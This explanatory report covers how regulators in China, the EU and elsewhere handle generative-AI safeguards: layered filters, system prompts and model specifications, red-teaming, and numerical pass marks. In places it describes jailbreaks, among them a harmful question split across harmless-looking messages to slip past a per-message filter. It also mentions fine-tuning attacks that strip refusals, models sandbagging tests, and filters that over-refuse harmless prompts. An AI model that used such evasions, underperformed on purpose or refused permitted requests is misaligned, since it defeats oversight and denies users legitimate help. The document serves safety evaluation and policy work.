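# Safeguards against harmful outputs in generative AI: what regulators require on mitigations, system prompts and repeated adversarial testing

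## What regulators can ask of a generative model provider

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. They learn from very large collections of existing material, some of it dangerous, and a model that can help with chemistry homework may also be able to help somebody make a poison. A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses someone else's model, such as a bank that runs its help desk on one. Regulators now ask providers to have working safeguards and keep a record of them, to disclose the instructions that steer a model, and to repeat adversarial testing over time. A safeguard here means any measure that makes a harmful output less likely or limits its damage. EU texts call it a mitigation.

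### One harmful request, step by step

When a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas from supermarket cleaning products, some of the safeguards were built into the model months earlier, during training.

The provider may have filtered the training data so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. NIST, the US government's standards institute, suggests in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that organisations review training data for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and remove it where appropriate. Filtering has gaps, though, because a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering in models that anyone can download, found that adding "circuit breaking" made filtered models robust to attacks that put examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking is a form of training that disrupts a model's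 internal processing as it heads towards harmful content.

The provider will also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot whose developer trains it to follow a written constitution that forbids help with a particular route to large-scale harm.

The model reads the user's message together with the system prompt, a set of instructions it received before the conversation began. A company that sells cleaning products might use the prompt to tell the model to warn customers which products they must never mix, and to say nothing about collecting or concentrating the resulting fumes.

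Separate programs, known as filters or classifiers, check both the user's requests and the model's answers. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, an input classifier rejects a harmful request at once and logs it. If the request gets through, an output classifier examines the request and the answer together and can block the answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that such filters recognise common encodings and text inside images, and that they check the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful question over many harmless-looking messages. It also recommends monitors that check the model's internal state instead of its words. These monitors are often harder to fool.

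Filters can block harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter named Jev on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts, and on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. In one set-up, the filter stopped 517 AdvBench prompts and 181 unsafe XSTest prompts before they reached the model, but it also stopped 24 harmless ones. Without the filter, the model refused three harmless prompts by the study's count, though one of these was a good answer that an automatic keyword check had wrongly logged as a refusal. The reported refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, therefore depends on how refusals are counted.

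If a user keeps trying to get harmful outputs, the developer can act against the account. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account, while a human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. Deployers do part of this work. Under Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, its guidance for businesses that build on its Claude models, each business can choose whether to pass on scrambled user IDs, which help Anthropic trace violations more precisely.

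The last step is correcting failures that people report. The hypothetical developer pays a bounty for reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped. It adds these jailbreaks to the training data for its model and classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. That schedule is demanding, and nothing suggests it is typical.

Safety engineers call this stacking of imperfect measures defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the same approach, from writing policies and influencing training to real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. A regulator therefore can't tell whether a product is safe from one layer alone. It also matters where the layers sit. If a provider publishes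 a model for anyone to download, copies run elsewhere keep only the safeguards built in during training, not the filters and account bans on the provider's own servers.

### System prompts and model specifications

A system prompt is ordinary text that whoever runs the service can rewrite in minutes without retraining the model. One model can therefore run under thousands of prompts at once, as a bank's help desk, a homework tutor and a flirtatious fictional character. Its behaviour under one prompt is weak evidence about its behaviour under another. A regulator who asks to see the system prompt has to specify the product and the date.

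A model specification is the provider's written account of how its model is meant to behave in any product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the best-known example as it stood in March 2026. At its core was a chain of command, which ranked instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, applied whatever a developer or user wrote. Defaults could be changed on request, so the model could mock a user who asked for it.

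OpenAI acknowledges the specification's limits. It covers only the model, not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. OpenAI usually writes it to run up to three months ahead of what its models actually do. The models also fall short of it for reasons that time alone will not fix. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. A regulator can therefore learn what the provider intends from a specification, and what the model was told to do in one product from a system prompt. The two can conflict. OpenAI promises in the specification never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but an outsider can hardly check that promise without seeing the messages.

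### Benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and monitoring

Laws use words such as "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences between them matter. NIST's (2025) pilot programme can illustrate them. One of its applications had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot. The spoilers represented more serious secrets, such as personal data or dangerous instructions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. NIST used three prompts about the series *Friends* for the spoiler application. The first told the application to reveal nothing beyond a certain episode, and the second asked about a character's love interests. Results are easy to compare because every system gets the same questions, but they are also easy to inflate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies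 in ten jurisdictions, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a system trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unseen questions. It recommends keeping questions or answers private.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, changing tactics as they go. NIST told its testers to use any approach they liked to get spoilers out of the application. They could also succeed by getting it to withhold harmless information, so an application that refused everything would have failed too. The method comes from the military and cybersecurity, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, notes that applying the method to AI leaves open who should take part and who decides what counts as a problem. According to NIST's 2024 guidance, the quality of the results depends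 on the team's background and expertise.

An auditor of documents need not use the application. The auditor would read the company's rule on spoilers, the test logs and the record of who approved the release, and check whether they agree. Monitoring starts once the public is using the product. The company reviews real conversations and complaints from viewers who learned an ending too soon. This catches failures that no tester imagined, but only after they have affected someone.

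The choice of test method can change the result. NIST scored each application's risk out of ten, with ten the highest. The spoiler application scored 2.29 on fixed prompts, 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 in field tests, where recruited people used it as ordinary viewers would. Part of the increase from red-teaming to field tests comes from the users' own ratings, which the fixed-prompt score doesn't include. On the expert annotators' labels alone, red-teaming gave the highest score, at 3.75. For a meal-planning application, fixed prompts gave the highest score by a wide margin, at 6.30 against 3.39 for red-teaming. The pilot was small and its scores measure general reliability as well as leaks, but the results don't support assuming that red-teaming always finds the most risk.

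Regulators have nonetheless come to favor adversarial testing. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that generative models create new content and their output shifts with small changes in wording, so a numerical pass mark is hard to set in advance. A government can instead list the outcomes it fears most and require independent testers to look for them.

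### Existence, documentation and effectiveness

A regulator may want to know whether a safeguard exists, whether the provider has documented it, and whether it works. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), separates these questions. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessment, and argue that the evidence and the plan are good enough. A list of safeguards establishes that they exist and are documented, but showing that they work also requires the stated requirements and the evidence.

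In the toxic gas example, suppose a provider installs an input filter that examines each message separately, and describes it accurately in a safety report. A tester asks which cleaning products contain chlorine, then what acids do to them, then how ventilation affects the result. After six such messages, the tester has information that the filter would have blocked if requested in a single message. An inspector who checked only that the safeguard existed and that the report was accurate would still pass the company.

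Effectiveness is harder to establish because it comes in degrees. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them while the developer records how long it takes. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). During the main test, the developer adds the time testers would have lost to account bans instead of actually banning them. This produces a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent. A further model estimates whether that effort would deter a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

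Someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and a law that only requires "effective" safeguards leaves that decision to the provider, at least until a regulator or court objects. The estimate of that risk is also only as good as the red team and the list of requests used to produce it.

### Legal instruments, principles and rules

A statute binds everyone within its scope but is slow to change. One example is the EU's ban on systems that lack safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. A code of practice is more detailed, and providers sign it voluntarily, often to show that they meet a statute. Technical standards are even more detailed. Governments can also buy only from providers that accept certain conditions, but this does not affect companies that do not want the contract. Finally, a regulator can order one company to fix one product. Such an order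 can be very precise, but it comes only after an incident has caused harm.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask how specific the requirements should be at each legal level. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For advanced AI, a rule might require a provider to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before release, while the matching principle would be that such systems should be safe and secure. Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking or worse, for which the chapter cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods, but also for more argument about who has complied.

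Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as good practice becomes established. They think reporting duties can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what information governments need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Duties to red-team should stay abstract, they argue, because the methods are new and the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies between models. A law written this way would probably be precise about paperwork but vague about whether safeguards work.

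The chapter assumes that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators lack expertise. Both assumptions weaken its case for principles, which let developers interpret their own duties and leave regulators to judge the result. Schuett and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend close oversight, perhaps with regulators permanently based in developers' offices, and an urgent effort to build up regulators' skills. If a government will not pay for that, detailed rules look better than the chapter suggests.

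Testing practice has advanced unevenly since 2024. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, and guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed. Both deal with automated evaluations. The Network's guidance expressly excludes red-teaming and the testing of safeguards, so the case for abstract duties in those areas has weakened little.

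### When to test again

A duty to test periodically needs a trigger for each test. A fixed date is the simplest trigger and the easiest to check, but a company can release several models between dates. A rule can instead require a test for each new version, but then someone must define what counts as a new version. NIST advises organisations to reassess a model after fine-tuning it (training it further on narrower material) or connecting it to an outside collection of documents, and a deployer may do either without the provider's involvement. A new system prompt can change behaviour just as much, even though the model stays the same. An incident can also trigger a test and is hard to overlook. NIST recommends reviewing the causes of each one, but if a company tests only after incidents, its customers will be the ones who find the failures.

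A safeguard can fail even when the product doesn't change. Under an annual test alone, a jailbreak that appears the day after the test could work for a year before anyone had a duty to look for it. UK AISI lists outside developments, including newly discovered ways around safeguards, among the reasons to test. Clymer and colleagues have their red team keep working for as long as the model is on the market, searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks as a real attacker would. The developer they describe forecasts risk one month ahead because they assume it needs a month to make repairs, a figure they admit is arbitrary. Some continuous outside testing already happens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers ongoing access to its systems and addressed weaknesses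 they found.

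## China: fixed pass marks before a service may launch

China has set several numerical pass marks for generative AI, although such marks are hard to set in advance. A provider whose chatbot or image generator could influence public opinion must test it before launch, and at least 90% of the sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, relies on an open-ended standard, the "state of the art".

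### The Interim Measures

The duty to test comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial translation. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface. They do not cover a laboratory that builds a model but never offers it to the public.

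Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and the rights of others, and work to make output more accurate. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, though a general-purpose public chatbot probably fits it. The Measures also contain no pass marks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set those in a technical document, TC260-003, published in February 2024.

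### From the first test to a filing number

A company that wants to launch a general chatbot must first check its training data under TC260-003, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company must sample each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Later, people check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Automatic checks cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must be acceptable.

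To prepare for testing, the company then compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and should update them every month. It also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each, one the model should refuse and one it should answer.

The 31 risks follow Article 4 of the Measures closely. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, but also terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, privacy and likeness. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

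For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 of its 2,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company then repeats the test using keyword matching instead of people, and again using a classifier. All three checks apply to the model's output before any filtering, so an answer that fails might still never reach a user.

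A separate test uses at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller sets. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a model that refused everything would presumably pass.

The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The report must state whether the service conforms to each provision and attach the evidence. If the company runs the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal assessment must sign the report. A service that misses a requirement may still pass if the company shows that another measure achieves the same effect or describes how it plans to comply later.

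The report then goes to the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing": the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office. Beijing's office, for example, introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months, according to a short news item, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A two-month average suggests that officials review the applications and that companies revise them along the way.

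Once a service has completed its filing, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds it to a public list. An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a simpler local registration. In both cases, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. The CAC's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), repeats this requirement.

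### What the 2025 standard changed

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed the technical document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The T in its number marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but its introduction links it to filing and registration. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that the standard keeps nearly all of the technical document's numbers.

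| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | 31 | 31 |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000, weekly updates | Same |
| Main question bank | At least 2,000, monthly updates | Same size, but covering every type of output and every language the service supports |
| Main test | 1,000 questions, 90% pass mark, in each of three checks (people, keywords, classifier) | 1,000 questions, 90% pass mark, in each of two checks (people, automatic tools) |
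| Questions to refuse | 300 sampled, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | 300 sampled, at most 5% refused | Same |
| Users who keep entering harmful requests | Provider acts after three in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces its own limit |

The wider question bank is probably the most useful change, because good answers to typed Chinese questions are weak evidence about a model's English answers or its images. The standard also adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a phone. Both documents require a new in-house assessment after "important" updates. Under the 2025 text, an evaluator also checks that a record exists for each one, although the text doesn't define "important".

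The 2025 requirements are looser in some respects. The 90% pass mark is now a requirement in the main text, but the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2025 requirements also drop the 2024 document's instruction that providers pay attention to models that might deceive humans or copy themselves, and to the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. None of these had its own entry among the 31 risks.

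Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the test that they must pass, which may have kept its requirements practical. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### How much a 90% pass mark can establish

A model whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time is two points below the requirement, but it can still pass by chance. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain 880 acceptable ones on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(1,000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10.3. To pass, the model needs at least 900, nearly two standard deviations above the average. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 2.7%, or one in 37.

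| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The sample is large enough to distinguish quite reliably between a model that answers 88% of questions acceptably and one that answers 92%, provided that the questions are representative and the judges make no mistakes. Chance matters even less if the bank holds only the minimum 2,000 questions, because the sample is then half of the bank. In that case, a model that would answer 88% of the whole bank acceptably has about a 0.4% chance of passing.

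Requiring a second check makes a lucky pass even less likely, if the company draws a new sample for it. The 88% model would pass two independent checks less than once in a thousand attempts. But TC260-003 sets no limit on the number of attempts. If a company ran a single check on this model ten times, with a fresh sample from a large bank each time, it would have about a 24% chance of passing at least once. The rules would be stronger if companies had to report every run.

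Luck affects the refusal test more because it uses only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, again two points below the pass mark, has about a 10% chance of passing.

A model can pass honestly with a score of exactly 90%, which means that 100 of its 1,000 answers contained at least one listed risk. At that rate, a million similar questions would produce about 100,000 such answers, and the provider would have to rely on its filters to stop them. The rate should be much lower in daily use, because ordinary users mostly ask about other things. But a user looking for weaknesses could get a much higher rate, because the main test does not require testers to adapt a question after the model refuses it.

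The pass mark also weights all failures equally, so a rude generalisation about an occupation lowers a model's score as much as an answer that promotes terrorism. Because the score pools all 31 risks, a model can fail completely on one of them and still score well. The bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism. If it holds 2,000 questions in total, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else acceptably would score about 97.5%.

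The refusal test doesn't reliably close this gap. If a bank of 500 questions includes 20 about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. The model can pass even if it fails to refuse 15 questions in the sample, so it could answer every terrorism question and usually still pass. The refusal bank need not include any questions about risks to health or privacy. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would fix much of this, but a dependable result would require far more than 20 or 50 questions per risk.

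### Political content and home-made questions

The advantage of the Chinese approach is that everybody knows what a pass requires. A company can plan for it, and a second tester with the same questions and grading guide can repeat the test. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals is also a good idea, since it stops providers from making a service safe by having it refuse questions it should answer.

What a pass shows about a service's safety depends on the questions, many of which are political. The minimum is 50 questions for each risk under "socialist core values" or discrimination, and 20 for each of the other 14 risks. A question bank built to those minimums would have as many questions on harming the national image as on promoting terrorism, and fewer on endangering somebody's health. CSET notes that many of the listed risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are recognised internationally,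 but that the guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

The rules on refusal require models to answer some political questions. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and a model that declined to discuss them would fail. Its answers must also not harm the national image or spread what the authorities regard as harmful falsehoods. Together the two tests push providers towards models that answer political questions in ways the authorities accept. This is harder for users to notice than a refusal, and outsiders who count only refusals would miss it.

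The other weakness is that the company writes its own test questions. It can make them easy without breaking any numerical rule, and it can train the model on them. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the standard doesn't require the company to keep those questions out of the official test, so training can inflate the score. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are really different, and the standard doesn't set how many must change.

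Provincial regulators could reduce the problem by testing models on their own secret questions and comparing the results with the company's. A company that scored 97% on its own questions and 85% on the regulator's would have to explain the difference. The CAC could also publish the scores. Its notice of November 2026 gives the number of services filed, but not how many applications failed or what the services scored, so the public can't tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily.

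### Filings and enforcement after launch

The public list has grown quickly. By the end of March 2025 it had 346 services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 1,245 services as of 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps registered locally. Beijing had 325 filings by late October, about a quarter of the total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

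Nearly 500 filings in ten months is a heavy workload if officials examine each one closely. The new standard gives them a common checklist, which should speed up reviews, but it may also encourage them to check the paperwork without testing the model.

After launch, the Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, publish a criticism or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking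 it.

The regulator also took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products is over six times the number of services and apps on the two lists in October, so most of the products can't have been on the lists. Some may never have needed to file, and one company may offer many of them, but the difference suggests that many of the problems come from products that never went through the launch tests.

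### Rules for human-like chat services

In 2026 China extended pre-launch assessment to harms that come more from a user's relationship with an AI service than from any single answer. The CAC and four other agencies published interim measures on human-like interaction services in April, and the measures took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft, released in late December 2025, as a significant move beyond content control towards addressing addiction and other psychological harm. It also warned that the effect would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

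The final version is fairly narrow. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it covers services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are excluded if they don't do this. General chatbots are a difficult case, because people can form attachments to them even if the provider never advertised them as companions.

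Providers within the scope may not encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally or flatter them so much that they become dependent. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. If a user seems to be in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must remind users who show signs of addiction that they are talking to an AI, and notify them after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to log out, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it (Article 19, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026).

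A tester could check the logout rule in a few minutes. Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, and a sample of 1,000 separate answers would hardly detect it. The rules require a safety assessment all the same, and City-Yuwa lists the occasions for it:

- the launch of a service or of a new human-like feature
- a major change caused by new technology
- one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
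- a risk to national security or the public interest
- other cases that the authorities specify

The user thresholds are a useful addition to the triggers in the older rules, since a service can become riskier because more people rely on it. The assessment must cover how the provider recognises users in crisis, how long people use the service, how old they are and how the provider handles complaints. Providers can't get this evidence from the 90% test because it comes from real use. Latham & Watkins report no numerical pass mark for these topics, so provincial officials, who review the reports in writing every year, will have to judge what is good enough. They can order a new assessment and inspect the company if it failed to carry one out. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

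The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. An order to stop the service or removal from the app stores would do far more damage to a large company.

The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules define their key concepts poorly and don't make clear enough which companies they cover. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would matter where one company runs a companion app on another's model. They also criticise the single standard for deciding who is vulnerable, and would take users' mental condition into account. A lonely adult in a depressive episode may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old, but the provider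 would have to collect very sensitive information about users' mental health to offer it.

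## The EU Code of Practice: safety reports and adversarial testing for the most advanced models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of the evaluation. The Act sets no pass mark for these models. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models digitally and physically secure, as CSET (2025) explains in a guide to the rules.

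Systemic risk means large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

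### How the Code fills in Article 55

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or what a provider must write down. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers both in its safety and security chapter. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from providers and civil society. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

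Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Article 55 still binds a company that does not sign the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a non-signatory must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta, for example, could design its own red-teaming procedure but would have to explain why it is adequate. Non-signatories should also expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail, according to the Commission guidelines described in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). CSET's term for the signatories' advantage, "presumption of conformity",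 is a little too strong, because the Act reserves it for harmonised technical standards.

### The four risks every signatory must assess

Before testing a model, a signatory must identify the systemic risks that it could pose. Four of them are compulsory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it significantly easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
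- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

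Much everyday harmful content falls outside all four. A chatbot that encourages one user's eating disorder isn't manipulating a population. Even a recipe for toxic gas from cleaning products may not count, since anyone can find out which products not to mix, so repeating the recipe hardly makes a chemical attack easier.

Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But a risk only qualifies as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A provider could argue that sexual deepfakes fail this test because much weaker image generators make them too. Under the Code, a large number of users makes a risk more serious, but the risk must still come from advanced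 capabilities. The EU has since dealt with sexual deepfakes and child abuse images through a separate ban.

Once a provider has identified the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable risk levels for each one based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model hasn't reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

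The Code mostly describes how good the tests must be, whereas Chinese rules specify how many questions a company must ask. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Providers can choose among benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They must also include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

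Under Appendix 3, a rigorous evaluation must produce accurate results that give evidence about behaviour outside the test and that other researchers can reproduce. One suggested way to show accuracy is to keep test questions out of the training data, which the Chinese standard doesn't require.

The Code requires "elicitation", meaning serious technical work to get the most out of the model. If testers only type a few direct questions about making a chemical weapon and the model refuses them all, the provider learns little about whether the model could help someone make one. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it the tools it would have in normal use. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could.

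Testers need suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They can use that version to find out how the model could help a would-be poisoner, then attack the safeguarded version to see how much of that help still gets through. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject, so here it would need someone who understands chemical weapons. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

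The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" (Measure 5.1). The Code's examples of such pressure include jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks that remove a model's refusals. Which safeguards are sufficient depends on how the provider releases the model. If anyone can download it, an attacker can fine-tune it, so refusals alone would probably not be enough.

The Code does not specify how many jailbreaks a sound safeguard may let through. The provider decides this and must justify the decision, add a safety margin for errors in the tests, and not release the model if the risk is too high.

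Providers must define acceptable risk in advance, but they can still change their criteria when a release is near, so CSET is only partly right that the requirement stops them from adjusting their tolerance. A provider sets out its criteria in a Safety and Security Framework, which covers how it manages risk across all its models. A provider that updates its framework must record why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The Office would therefore see a last-minute change made to suit a release, but the provider doesn't need its permission.

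The Code is more concrete about model theft, perhaps because cybersecurity is an older field. Providers must protect their models at least against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

### External evaluators and the exceptions

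Because providers have an interest in favourable results, the Code requires qualified external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own team (Appendix 3.5). These evaluators may not depend on the provider for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The provider must give them the same kind of access, information and time as its internal team.

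A provider can do without independent evaluators if it looks early and can't find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so this exception is realistic. It also means a shortage of evaluators won't delay a release.

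External evaluators are also unnecessary if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The provider compares the two on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk in question. The new model must not score noticeably higher, and the provider must have no other reason to think it is materially more dangerous. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already gone through the whole process. But the older model can also be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, and so may never have had a full assessment under it, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

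After release, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get access to the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, where these exist. The provider may not train on their tests without permission, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It may delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except where publishing would materially increase the risk, for example by revealing an unfixed jailbreak. The similarly-safe exception also applies here.

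### What the AI Office and the public receive

The provider compiles its results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation false. It describes every safeguard and its limitations, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It also includes the model specification with the system prompt, any available reports from external evaluators, and an outline of how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months.

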